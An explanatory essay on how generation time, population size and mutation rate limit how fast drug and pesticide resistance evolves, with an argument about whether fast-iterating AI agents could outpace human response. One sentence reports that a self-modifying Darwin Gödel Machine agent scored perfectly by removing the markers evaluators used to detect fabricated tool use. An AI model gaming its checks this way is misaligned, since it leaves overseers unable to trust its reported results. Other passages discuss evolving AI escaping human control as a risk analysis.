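# Generation time and population size as limits on the speed of blind adaptation

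## Blind adaptation and why its speed matters

Evolution by natural selection is a change in a population's inherited traits that occurs because some individuals leave more offspring than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives three conditions for it, which go back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. None of these conditions requires foresight. Natural selection is therefore a *blind optimizer*, a process that accumulates changes that happen to work, through trial and selection, without predicting outcomes.

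Blind adaptation can do harm within a single patient. Chen, Huang and Shie (2020), in *Evolution of Multi-Resistance to Vancomycin, Daptomycin, and Linezolid in Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, studied a person who had MRSA, a bacterium that many common antibiotics no longer kill, in the blood for 1,356 days. Doctors treated the infection repeatedly but could not clear it. The researchers sequenced the genomes of 32 successive samples of the bacterium, which became harder to treat over time with vancomycin, daptomycin and linezolid, drugs used when the usual ones fail.

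A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and dividing. The copying is very accurate, but it sometimes introduces an error, called a *mutation*. Most mutations do nothing useful and many do damage, but occasionally one makes a cell slightly harder for a drug to kill. That cell has no advantage without the drug and may well be outcompeted, but when the drug is in the blood, its neighbours die faster than it does. Its daughter cells inherit the mutation, and after enough divisions most of the surviving bacteria carry it. When the doctor switches drugs, the process starts again from this new population. The infection outlasted several of the doctors' treatment plans even though no cell anticipated vancomycin.

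One patient does not show how often this happens, but there are other cases. In *Population Genomics of Reduced Vancomycin Susceptibility in Staphylococcus aureus*, Rishishwar, Kraft and Jordan (2016) examined bacteria of the same species from another patient, in whom vancomycin gradually lost its effect, and found mutations in both known and novel genes.

### Population size, mutation rate, advantage and generation time

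How soon a resistant variant appears depends first on how often the necessary mutation occurs. The *mutation rate* is the probability that a given piece of DNA changes in one round of copying. Multiplying it by population size gives the *mutation supply*, the number of new mutations of a given kind that enter the population each generation. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses a rate of 10⁻⁸ errors per DNA base per generation. At that rate, the supply of one specific single-base mutation in a population of one million is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01, or one new copy every hundred generations on average. In a population of one billion, it is ten copies per generation.

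"Population size" can mean two things. *Census population size* is the number of individuals alive now. *Effective population size* is the size of an idealized population that would show the same random fluctuation in gene frequencies as the real one. In the idealized population, numbers stay constant and every individual has the same chance of leaving offspring. The effective size is usually smaller than the census size, sometimes enormously, because real populations crash and a few individuals often produce most of the next generation.

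When a population's size changes over time, its long-run effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of its sizes, which is dominated by the small values. If a population stays at one million for nine generations and falls to one thousand in the tenth, as might happen to bacteria when a drug arrives, the harmonic mean is about 9,900, while the ordinary average is about 900,000. Roughly, census size determines how many mutations arise, and effective size determines how much chance affects whether they spread or disappear. Yudkowsky's essay uses a single number for both, which is fine for a sense of scale but could be badly misleading about a real infection.

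The *selection coefficient*, written *s*, is the proportional reproductive advantage of a variant. If *s* = 0.03, carriers leave 3% more offspring than non-carriers. This advantage compounds, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.03 each generation and about nineteenfold over a hundred generations. The value of *s* depends on the environment as well as the variant. A resistance mutation that also slows the cell's growth can have a large positive *s* during treatment and a negative one afterwards.

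A beneficial variant can still be lost by chance while it is rare, because its few carriers may die by accident before they reproduce. On Yudkowsky's figures, a new mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading. A variant reaches *establishment* when it has become common enough that chance alone is unlikely to remove it. Its rise from rarity to near universality is called a *sweep*.

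Asimov Press' *Metaphors for Biology* points out that years are a poor unit for evolutionary rates because evolution works through changes between one generation and the next. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that what matters is "not absolute time, but the number of generations". Absolute time still matters a great deal to a patient or a health ministry, however. *Generation time* lets us convert between generations and absolute time. It is the average time between an individual's birth and the birth of its offspring, or between rounds of copying in a microbe or virus. If the MRSA in the patient's blood had divided once an hour (an assumption for illustration; growth inside a body can be much slower), it would have gone through about 32,500 generations in the 1,356 days. Humans, at 25 years a generation, would need over 800,000 years to go through as many.

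### Adaptation time and response time

*Adaptation time* is the calendar time a harmful variant needs to appear and spread:

adaptation time = generation time × (generations until the variant appears + generations until it spreads)

"Appears" has to mean that a copy arises which goes on to establish itself, since copies that die out at once don't count. Suppose a variant takes 100 generations to appear and another 800 to spread. With a generation time of one hour, the adaptation time is about five and a half weeks. With a generation time of one month it is 75 years, and with 25 years it is 22,500 years. The variant, its advantage and the size of the population are the same in every case. (Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use the phrase "adaptation time" for a number of generations and leave mutation out of their model, so their figures need converting before anyone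 can compare them with a calendar.)

*Response time* is the calendar time people need to detect a threat, decide on a measure and put it into effect:

response time = detection + decision + development + deployment

In the hospital, a laboratory has to notice that a sample of bacteria survives a dose that should kill it. A doctor has to choose a different treatment, somebody has to have developed a drug that still works, and the drug has to reach the patient. For a whole country, the same stages involve surveillance networks, regulators and manufacturers. The stages can overlap, so adding up their durations will, if anything, overestimate the total response time. Preparation can also shorten a stage to almost nothing, as when the hospital pharmacy already stocks a second antibiotic and no time is needed to develop one.

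If response time is shorter than adaptation time, people can act before the variant has taken over, and can do so again when the next one arises. If it is longer, the variant is nearly everywhere by the time the countermeasure arrives, and its successor may already be spreading. Whether an adaptation is fast or slow therefore depends on how quickly people can respond. An adaptation that takes ten years is slow for a hospital that can change drugs in a day, but fast for an industry that needs fifteen years to bring a new drug to market.

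Nobody can detect a resistant cell before it exists, so people who only react to resistance can't start until the variant has appeared. They have to respond before it spreads, and a long wait for it to appear gives them no extra time to do so. The wait helps people who use it to prepare, for example by setting up surveillance or developing the replacement drug.

### Whether slowness carries over to machines

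Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out in his 2007 essay to calculate how limited natural selection is. Using a standard formula for the spread of a beneficial gene, he finds that a variant with a 3% advantage needs an average of 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000. Adaptations with several interdependent parts are much harder to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also carry gene A. While only 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. So B has little chance until A has spread because of its own advantage. A human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because programmers can make one part in anticipation of another.

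In this account, blind adaptation is slow mainly because it lacks foresight and so needs more generations. The essay does not address generation time, so it is a good argument that blind search is inefficient per generation but a much weaker argument that it is slow in elapsed time.

Remmelt Ellen, who argues that evolution would eventually put fully autonomous AI beyond human control, accepts that biological evolution was slow but denies that this implies anything about artificial systems. Part of Ellen's argument is that engineers who call evolution a poor algorithm are comparing it with methods such as stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used to train neural networks. Programmers can choose which algorithm to run on a computer, but nobody can switch off selection in the physical world, where any code whose effects help it persist will tend to become more common.

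Ellen's other points concern speed. Biological information has to travel as matter. Humans take about two decades to produce another generation, and bacteria can pass DNA sideways only to cells close by. By contrast, replacement hardware could take days to produce, and software can reach the other side of the planet in seconds. Changes in software also don't have to be random. A system that learns computes its own changes, which gives selection better material than copying errors.

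This seems a sound objection to inferring AI's speed from the history of life. The pace of biological evolution reflects the properties of DNA, cells and bodies, and there is no reason to expect the same pace from a system without them. But that doesn't show that AI would adapt quickly, and Ellen offers no measured rate. The seconds mentioned in the argument are the time it takes to make a copy. A copy only contributes to adaptation once it has done something in the world and become more or less common as a result, which could take far longer. Ellen also has in mind AI that maintains and reproduces its own hardware, which is far more than a program that can retry a failed task.

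Lo and Zhao quantify the effect of learning in a simulated population. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth that follows a change in the environment. This falls to 22 generations if individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, and to 6.2 if they can in addition generate one variant of themselves per generation and build on it. These figures depend on the chosen parameters. For instance, only one individual in 10,000 starts out adapted, which makes selection alone look slow. The model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction by a random amount, so the search is not truly blind.

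### The argument in four steps

If slowness is what makes blind optimizers manageable, then faster ones ought to be a worry even if they are no cleverer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Blind optimizers do harm. Selection produces drug-resistant bacteria and pesticide-proof insects, although nothing in the process aims at harm.
2. People cope because the search is slow: adaptation time is usually longer than response time.
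3. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to pursue a task through a series of actions, could search quickly in many copies, even without much foresight.
4. So the slowness that protected people would be gone.

In the third step, the counterpart of generation time is *iteration time*, the time an AI agent needs to make one attempt, see the result and start the next. The parallel is loose because an agent that tries again has not reproduced, and whether its next attempt builds on the last depends on what it retains.

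Parts of the argument are decades old. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms would evolve at an "extremely rapid" pace because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. Hendrycks describes a hypothetical future in which several generations of AI pass within minutes, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raises the possibility that AIs could "evolve unspeakably quickly compared with us".

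In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned of AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming" in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the three overstate how close the danger is, which they dispute in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* comes closest to making the whole argument. It says that a bacterium must wait for a lucky mutation, that evolvable AI would not have to, and that smarter systems become harder to contain. But it leaves the second step implicit, and it attributes the speed to AI redesigning itself on purpose, which is foresight rather than blind adaptation. The four-step version of the argument is therefore a reconstruction.

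Lo and Zhao come close to its last two steps when they conclude that oversight must keep pace with AI development, but they worry more about direction than speed. If the test that selects improvements measures the wrong thing, more search reaches the wrong behaviour sooner. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect fabricated tool use. The first step therefore has at least one small analogue in software.

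The second step looks weaker. Bacteria adapt quickly in clock time, yet people mostly manage to live with them. If that is because of hygiene or a stock of different drugs, losing the protection that slow adaptation provides would matter less than the argument implies.

Speed and numbers are the easy part of the third step. Lo and Zhao relate OpenAI's account that roughly 10,000 agents working at once took about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. But those agents reasoned about the mathematics and shared what they found, so their work is weak evidence about search without foresight. It is also unclear when 10,000 copies of an agent make 10,000 different attempts rather than repeating the same one.

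Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth follows only if response time doesn't fall too. It could fall, because people can use AI to detect threats and develop countermeasures. The argument therefore depends on whether AI agents can find and spread harmful strategies in less time than people need to respond, and testing it requires estimates of both times.

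## How long a harmful variant takes to appear

A harmful variant can take from less than one generation to billions of generations to appear. This wait is the first part of adaptation time. It depends on population size and, even more, on how many separate mutations the variant needs.

### The wait for one mutation

If a population has *N* individuals that each carry a single copy of their genes, as bacteria do, and a specific mutation occurs at rate *u*, each generation produces *N* × *u* new mutants on average. With a million individuals and a rate of 10⁻⁸, this is the 0.01 per generation calculated earlier, or one mutant every hundred generations.

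To see how many of these mutants escape early loss by chance, suppose that the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + *s* for carriers (technically, that it follows a Poisson distribution), and let *p* be the probability that one mutant's line survives for good. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out, which gives the equation

1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*)

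When *s* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*. This is why a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance in Yudkowsky's essay, and Barton (2010), in *Understanding Adaptation in Large Populations*, uses the same approximation for insects. Mutants that go on to establish themselves therefore arise at a rate of *N* × *u* × 2*s* per generation, and the average wait for one is

wait ≈ 1 / (2*Nus*) generations

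For a million individuals, a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and an advantage of 10%, the wait is 1 / (2 × 10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ × 0.1) = 500 generations.

The wait varies widely around its average of 500 generations. There is about a 10% chance that a successful mutant arises within the first 53 generations, and a 5% chance that it takes more than 1,500. Time already spent waiting doesn't shorten the expected wait ahead, so after 400 generations without a successful mutant, the average remaining wait is still 500. The variation matters because people often have to worry about the first success in any of many populations. If a thousand patients each carry a million bacteria, the first successful mutant among them arises after half a generation on average, just as it would in a single population of a billion.

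The factor of 2 in the formula is also approximate. Solving the equation exactly for a 10% advantage gives a survival chance of 17.6% instead of 20%, which lengthens the wait to about 570 generations. Fisher (2007), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, assumes that births and deaths happen continuously and at random, so luck matters more, and finds a survival chance of about *s* instead of 2*s*, which makes the wait 1,000 generations. An error of this size would rarely change a conclusion about whether people can respond in time, because the other quantities vary much more.

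With a billion individuals, for example, ten mutants arise every generation and about two of them succeed. The average wait is half a generation, which is negligible in practice. A successful mutant still needs a few generations to become reasonably secure, which on Fisher's account happens once it has about 1/*s* copies, or ten here. Mutation rates vary even more widely. Fisher's figures per DNA base range from roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the most accurate bacteria to 10⁻⁴ in some viruses. In the population of one million, the wait would be about 16,000 generations at the bacterial rate and a small fraction of one generation at the viral rate.

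These waiting times apply only if the population stays the same size, and an effective drug shrinks it. If a drug halves a population of a million bacteria each generation, the later generations contain about a million cells in total, so the expected number of new resistant mutants before the infection dies out is only about 0.01. If there were a billion bacteria when treatment began, the expected number would be about ten.

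### HIV within one patient

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, is close to the extreme case. In *HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996) gave patients a drug that stops the virus from producing infectious particles and measured how quickly the virus disappeared from their blood. They calculated that an infected person produces roughly 10 billion virus particles a day. In *HIV Population Dynamics in Vivo*, Coffin (1995) put the virus's mutation rate at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per base per round of copying, which is thousands of times the usual rate in bacteria.

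Most virus particles never infect a cell and so never reproduce, which means these two numbers can't simply be multiplied. If we assume for illustration that one in a thousand does, there are still 10 million new infections a day. Each base can change into three others, so the rate for one specific change is around 10⁻⁵, and the patient acquires about 100 new copies of every possible single-base mutation each day. If one of those mutations gives a 10% advantage under a drug, about 20 of its 100 daily copies would establish themselves, and the average wait for a successful one is a little over an hour.

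If a single mutation can defeat a drug, the wait for that mutation barely protects the drug. The wait would reach a month only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### Which population size counts

The formula contains only one *N*, although census size and effective size can be very different. If a few individuals leave most of the offspring, a mutant's survival chance falls from 2*s* to about 2*s* × *N*ₑ/*N*, where *N*ₑ is the effective size. The census size then cancels out and the wait becomes 1 / (2*N*ₑ*us*).

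Census size still matters, because the *N*ₑ in this formula is the effective size over the few generations in which the new mutation is rare. Barton estimates that uneven reproduction and similar short-term factors make this at most about ten times smaller than the census size. Published effective sizes usually cover a much longer period, because geneticists infer them from the amount of harmless variation in a species' DNA, which takes a very long time to build up and which a single population crash can destroy.

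As a result, genetic diversity is a poor measure of how many individuals are alive now. *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017) reports that population sizes vary across species by more than 20 orders of magnitude, while genetic diversity varies over only a tiny part of that range. Biologists call this mismatch Lewontin's paradox.

Karasov, Messer and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, use an example to show how misleading long-term effective population size can be. Their hypothetical fruit fly population spends 90% of its time at an effective size of 10 billion and 10% at 100,000, switching about every thousand generations. Its long-term effective size is the harmonic mean, roughly one million. But 90% of the time the population is 10,000 times larger than that, and nearly all useful mutations arise during these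 booms. A new insecticide is also far more likely to arrive during a boom than during a crash. According to Karasov and colleagues, HIV's effective size, inferred from diversity, is likewise many orders of magnitude below its census size.

### Insecticide resistance in fruit flies

Karasov and colleagues tested this on *Ace*, a gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that codes for an enzyme nerves need. Two common families of insecticide, organophosphates and carbamates, block this enzyme. Farmers began using them in the 1950s and 1960s. Four known mutations in *Ace* make flies resistant. Any one gives moderate resistance to about three quarters of organophosphates, and three together give strong resistance to nearly all of them.

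The researchers compared the gene in 93 strains of fly. Nine came from Africa, where the species originated; ten descended from flies caught in Europe, Asia or America before the 1950s; and 74 came from recent collections in North America and Australia. The researchers estimated that about 40% of strains in the modern North American and Australian populations carried resistance mutations. Some strains carried three.

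Researchers looked at the DNA around resistance mutations to find out whether each had arisen once or several times. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, and a particular version of such a stretch is called a haplotype. One mutation was found in a typically Australian haplotype in Australia, in a different one common in North America, and in a third, African-looking one in Africa. If all resistant flies descended from one original mutant, the mutation should be in much the same haplotype everywhere. The same mutation therefore most likely occurred at least three times, and probably more than once within single regions.

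All this happened in about 50 years, or 1,000 to 1,500 fly generations, which is hard to explain if the effective population size is the usual one million. Each fly carries two copies of the gene, so a million flies carry two million copies. The paper uses a mutation rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per base, and only one in three changes at a site produces the resistant version. At that rate, a resistance mutation with a 10% advantage would take about 3,000 generations to establish itself once in a population of one million, compared with about 30 generations in a population of 100 million.

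Karasov and colleagues then simulated 1,500 generations of insecticide use under many assumptions about migration, the strength of selection and the mixing of DNA between chromosomes. Strong selection alone could produce the triple mutant in a small population, but not the variety of haplotypes. Both became common only when the population was around 100 million or more. The gene didn't seem to have an unusually high mutation rate, so they concluded that the recent effective population was at least 100 times larger than the usual estimate, though elsewhere they give ten times as the minimum and 100 or more as the more likely value.

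### How far the fruit-fly result extends

Messer and Petrov (2013), two of the same authors, later argued more generally in *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps* that the surprising speed with which organisms adapt to pesticides and antibiotics suggests an abundant supply of useful variation. In a *soft sweep*, several copies of a beneficial mutation on different haplotypes spread together, whereas in a *hard sweep* a single copy and its descendants take over.

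Jeffrey Jensen, a population geneticist, thinks his colleagues have generalized far too quickly from cases like *Ace*. In *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps* (2014), he notes that the great majority of evidence contradicts an effective population size above 100 million for fruit flies. Useful mutations also make up a very small share of all mutations. In one influenza experiment that Jensen reviews, only 11 of 13,588 sites in the virus's genome seemed to offer a benefit under an antiviral drug. Even when several useful mutations arise at once, one mutation or combination is usually slightly better than the others and replaces them.

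The argument about population size seems a weak answer to Karasov and colleagues. Most estimates of the fly's effective size come from its harmless genetic diversity, and the dispute is over whether that diversity is a good guide to recent numbers. The argument about competing mutations is more convincing, but it concerns how many lineages are left at the end of a sweep, and the competition does not delay the first successful mutant.

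Jensen has a stronger case about other species. Barton reckons there may be more than a million fruit flies in a single orchard, and the result for them doesn't apply to animals that number in the thousands. Whether it applies to humans, or even to the rest of the fly's genome, is unsettled. Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, examined three later studies that had found widespread soft sweeps in humans, fruit flies and HIV, and found that the methods in all three were prone to very high rates of false positives. Johri, Stephan and Jensen (2022), in *Soft selective sweeps*, were still arguing with other researchers about flies and HIV. The narrower question that matters for pesticide resistance is whether the right mutation arose quickly and more than once, and for *Ace* it probably did.

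Researchers observed a more recent case as it happened. The two-spotted spider mite is a crop pest that has evolved resistance to at least 11 groups of pesticides. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent mutations drive the rapid evolution of pesticide resistance*, tracked its response to cyetpyrafen, a pesticide that went on sale in China in 2017. All seven populations tested in 2017 and 2018 were susceptible. One of the 14 tested in 2020 was highly resistant, as were eight of the ten tested in 2021. The concentration needed to kill half of the mites was on average 877 times higher in resistant populations than in susceptible ones.

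The mites could evolve resistance in many ways. Cao and colleagues found 15 different mutations in the two genes that code for the pesticide's target, and five of them changed the same amino acid in one protein. Several of the mutations appeared on more than one haplotype, which again suggests that each arose more than once. Having many mutations that would work shortens the wait, because their rates add together. If 15 mutations would work equally well, the wait in the earlier example falls from 500 generations to about 33.

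Mites also seem to need smaller populations than the flies do to evolve resistance rapidly, which is one reason not to treat 100 million as a threshold. Cao and colleagues estimate that an effective population of about 2.3 million would account for the number of new mutations they saw. They used the fruit fly's mutation rate because the mite's own is uncertain.

### Variants that already exist

So far, this section has measured the wait from when the drug or pesticide arrives. But mutations also occur beforehand, so the variant may already be present. Biologists call this *standing variation*. In that case, the variant only has to spread.

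The chance that a population adapts using existing copies of a harmful variant depends on how much the variant reduces its carriers' reproduction before it becomes useful. A mutation that reduces reproduction by a proportion *c* keeps arising at rate *u* while selection keeps removing it, and the two balance when its frequency is about *u*/*c*. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and a 5% reduction in reproduction, that is one individual in five million. A population of one million would contain 0.2 carriers on average, so usually none. Even if the mutation gives a 10% advantage once a drug is introduced, the chance that an existing copy spreads is at most about 4%. A population of a billion contains around 200 carriers, and at least one copy is practically certain to spread.

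Resistance mutations are usually harmful when the drug or insecticide is absent. Jensen reviews an experiment by Kassen and Bataillon in which more than 95% of 665 resistance mutations in one bacterial species were harmful without the antibiotic. In fruit flies, the *Ace* mutations reduce reproduction by 5 to 20% without insecticide. Karasov and colleagues calculate that in a population of one million, the chance of resistance arising from copies of the mutations already present would be about 1% at most, even if selection for them were extremely strong.

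The mites show how hard it can be to tell old mutations from new ones. Cao and colleagues examined 2,317 mites collected before the pesticide's release. They state in their summary that none carried any of the 15 mutations, but their detailed results list one mutation in one population, where it was not found again later. The other 14 were absent from the early samples, but a sample of this size can't rule out rare mutations. Each female carries two copies of the gene, and a mutation with a frequency of around 1 in 1,500 could be missed in about 4,600 copies. In a field population of a million mites, that frequency could mean over a thousand copies. Cao and colleagues therefore think the mutations were probably new but say they can't prove it.

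They also ran a selection experiment, which offers some support for new mutation. They bred mites from one field population in the laboratory and repeatedly exposed them to the pesticide. After 66 generations, or about two years, every mite in the selected line carried two resistance mutations that the researchers had not detected in the original population or in an unexposed line. They couldn't completely exclude contamination, because mites are tiny and spread easily.

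In very large populations, it hardly matters which explanation is right. Barton points out that existing copies typically date back only about 1/*c* generations, since selection soon removes older ones. The new copies that contribute to resistance arise within about 1/*s* generations of the pesticide's arrival, because later ones start too late to contribute much. If *c* is 5% and *s* is 10%, the existing copies come from roughly the last 20 generations and the new ones from roughly the next ten. Either way, someone who starts looking for a countermeasure when the pesticide goes on sale has no time before resistance appears.

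Resistance can arise independently several times in larger animals too. Barton mentions several outbreaks of resistance to the poison warfarin among British rats in the late 1950s, each involving a different version of the same gene.

### Variants that need two or more mutations

The wait is much longer if a variant needs two mutations and neither is any use without the other. The probability that both occur in the same cell division is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶. In the population of one million, a successful double mutant would take about 50 billion generations to arise that way.

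But the two mutations don't have to happen at once. Suppose the first is neutral, neither helping nor harming its carriers. Its frequency then changes only by chance, and occasionally such a mutation spreads through the whole population. Each neutral mutant has a probability of 1/*N* of doing this, and *N* × *u* arise each generation, so the population size cancels out and the wait is 1/*u*, or 100 million generations. After that, the second mutation would need only another 500 generations.

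There is a quicker route, in which the second mutation arises while the first is still rare. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) worked out its mathematics in *Stochastic Tunnels in Evolutionary Dynamics*, and Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) extended it to more mutations and to populations of any size in *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys*. Fisher gives an intuitive version:

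1. A line of neutral mutants that starts with one individual has a chance of about 1/*t* of surviving for *t* generations. If it does, it will have grown to about *t* individuals.
2. In that time, roughly *t*² individuals have lived in the line. Each had a chance *u* of acquiring the second mutation, and each double mutant had a chance of about *s* of establishing itself. The expected number of successful double mutants is therefore about *u* × *s* × *t*².
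3. This number reaches one when *t* = 1/√(*us*). For the values used here, that is about 32,000 generations.
4. A neutral mutant therefore has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting a line that lasts long enough to succeed. A new one arises every hundred generations, so the average wait is about 3.2 million generations.

In Fisher's model, where the survival chance is *s*, the wait for two mutations is 1 / (*Nu*√(*us*)) generations. In the model with a survival chance of 2*s*, which gave 500 generations for one mutation, the wait for two is about 1.6 million. The wait for a real organism depends on how its numbers of offspring vary, but both models give a few million generations, which is far shorter than 100 million but still several thousand times longer than the wait for one mutation.

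If the first mutation is harmful, its lines die out much sooner. If it reduces fitness by 5%, a line contains an average of about 1/0.05 = 20 individuals in total before it disappears. The second mutation then has little opportunity to occur, and the wait rises to about 2.5 billion generations. Much smaller reductions also matter. By Fisher's calculation, the first mutation behaves as though it were neutral only if it reduces fitness by less than √(*us*), which is about 0.003% here and much too small for most experiments to detect.

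The average waits below use the same mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and the same final advantage of 10%, with a survival chance of 2*s*.

| What the variant needs | One million individuals | One billion individuals |
|---|---|---|
| One mutation | 500 generations | 0.5 generations |
| Two mutations, the first neutral | 1.6 million generations | about 9,000 generations |
| Two mutations, the first costing 5% | 2.5 billion generations | 2.5 million generations |

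The figure of 9,000 needs a separate calculation because, in a population of a billion, there isn't time for any one line to grow for tens of thousands of generations. Ten new neutral mutants arise every generation, so after *t* generations there are on average about 10*t* of them, spread over many lines. As they accumulate, the chance that one of them produces a successful double mutant rises steadily, and this typically happens after around 9,000 generations. A larger population therefore makes both simple and complicated variants much easier to reach, but in these cases the wait is still substantial.

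*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) models populations that can evolve either one mutation that helps immediately or a better combination that doesn't help until it is complete. In the model, populations of intermediate size were the most likely to evolve the immediately helpful mutation, even when it led to a dead end. Both smaller and larger populations were more likely to reach the better combination.

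Many variants need several mutations but involve no such obstacle, because every step helps. The triple *Ace* mutant in fruit flies is an example. One mutation already protects a fly from many insecticides, so its carriers multiply, and a second mutation then has many more flies in which to occur. In simulations by Karasov and colleagues, large populations usually produced the triple mutant before any single or double mutant had taken over. If a pest needs three mutations to resist a chemical, we therefore can't say much about how long resistance will take to appear unless we also know what one or two of them do.

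Doctors can create an obstacle deliberately by giving several drugs at once. In the HIV example, there were 10 million new infections a day and a rate of 10⁻⁵ for each specific mutation. If the virus needed two particular mutations at once to resist the drugs, a resistant virus would arise about once every three years. If it needed three, one would arise about once in 270,000 years. These estimates are too long, since some viruses will already carry one of the mutations when treatment starts, and a patient who misses doses may give the others time to accumulate. Still, requiring an extra mutation can greatly delay resistance, even in a population where any single mutation arises within hours.

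### Malaria and two drugs

*A framework for assessing the risk of resistance for anti-malarials in development* reports that malaria parasites took decades to evolve resistance to the drug chloroquine, but evolved resistance to another drug, atovaquone, almost as soon as doctors began using it. The paper attributes the difference to the number of mutations involved, which is several in one gene for chloroquine and only one, in a different gene, for atovaquone.

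White (2004) estimates in *Antimalarial Drug Resistance* that resistance to atovaquone arises about once in 10¹² parasite multiplications, and resistance to chloroquine about once in 10²⁰. A very heavily infected adult can carry nearly 10¹³ parasites, according to *Hyperparasitaemia and low dosing are an important source of anti-malarial drug resistance*. On average, one such patient would therefore produce about ten atovaquone-resistant parasites, but only about one in ten million such patients would produce a chloroquine-resistant parasite.

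White inferred the chloroquine number from how often resistance had emerged, fewer than ten times in about fifty years, rather than from a measured mutation rate. (*Role of Different Pfcrt and Pfmdr-1 Mutations in Conferring Resistance* counts six places of origin around the world.) That count misses resistant parasites that died with their host or that no mosquito passed on. The figure therefore reflects both how rarely the mutations occur and how rarely parasites carrying them survive and spread, so resistant parasites may well have arisen more often than it implies.

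At least some of the speed at which malaria parasites evolve resistance to atovaquone might come from standing variation instead of new mutation. *The genomic architecture of antimalarial drug resistance* describes laboratory work on the parasite's mitochondria, the parts of the cell that contain the relevant gene. Each parasite has about 22 copies of the mitochondrial genome, and in some parasites a few copies already carry the resistance mutation. Those parasites evolve resistance more readily, apparently by multiplying the mutated copies.

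The same review reports that parasites with these mutations cannot complete their development in mosquitoes, so they can make treatment fail in one patient but can't easily spread to others. Atovaquone resistance appears very quickly but spreads poorly, which is a good reason to estimate the time it takes to appear separately from the time it takes to spread.

### Citrate in Lenski's bacteria

The best-known long wait in a laboratory occurred in an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. His group keeps twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks and transfers a small part of each to fresh liquid every day. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria live on, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present.

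In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported that one of twelve populations had begun to grow on citrate after about 31,500 generations. The other eleven had not, although each had gone through billions of mutations by then. An ordinary single mutation should have appeared many times in populations that size.

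To find out why it had taken so long, the researchers restarted evolution from samples of the successful population frozen at different times. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria frozen during the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples sometimes evolved the ability again. The researchers concluded that at least one earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the final step more likely. That mutation had either spread for a reason unrelated to its later effect on citrate use or drifted by chance.

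The 31,500 generations that Lenski's bacteria took to use citrate depended on the conditions they grew in. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* under conditions that rewarded citrate use much more directly, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains, some in as few as 12 generations. Lenski's bacteria had glucose every day, so a cell with a weak ability to use citrate gained little from it. A long wait under one set of conditions is therefore poor evidence that the wait will be long when the variant becomes more advantageous, as it does when farmers or doctors start relying on a single chemical.

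## How generation time sets the speed of spread

After a harmful variant appears, it still has to spread. The number of generations this takes depends mainly on the variant's advantage and only weakly on population size. Because generation times differ, the same sweep can take a year in one species and ten thousand years in another.

### The three phases of a sweep

At first the variant has so few carriers that luck matters more than its advantage, and most variants die out at this stage. In Fisher's analysis, a variant that survives typically needs about 1/*s* generations to establish itself, or ten if *s* = 0.1.

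The number of carriers then grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1 + *s* each generation, because carriers are still a small minority and so compete almost entirely with non-carriers.

Growth slows, or saturates, once carriers make up a large share of the population, because they then compete mostly with each other. The remaining non-carriers decline exponentially until chance eliminates the last few.

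A short calculation gives the total. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to *N* and has to reach about *N* to 1, an increase by a factor of *N*². Each generation multiplies it by 1 + *s*, which is close to e^*s* when *s* is small. After *t* generations it has therefore grown by a factor of e^(*st*), and setting this equal to *N*² gives

spread time ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

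Yudkowsky uses this formula, and his figures are correct. For a gene with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, it gives 2 × 11.513 / 0.03 = 768 generations. With 500,000 individuals, it gives 2 × 13.122 / 0.03 = 875. In another of his examples, a gene with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million human hunter-gatherers, or about 69,000 years at 25 years per generation.

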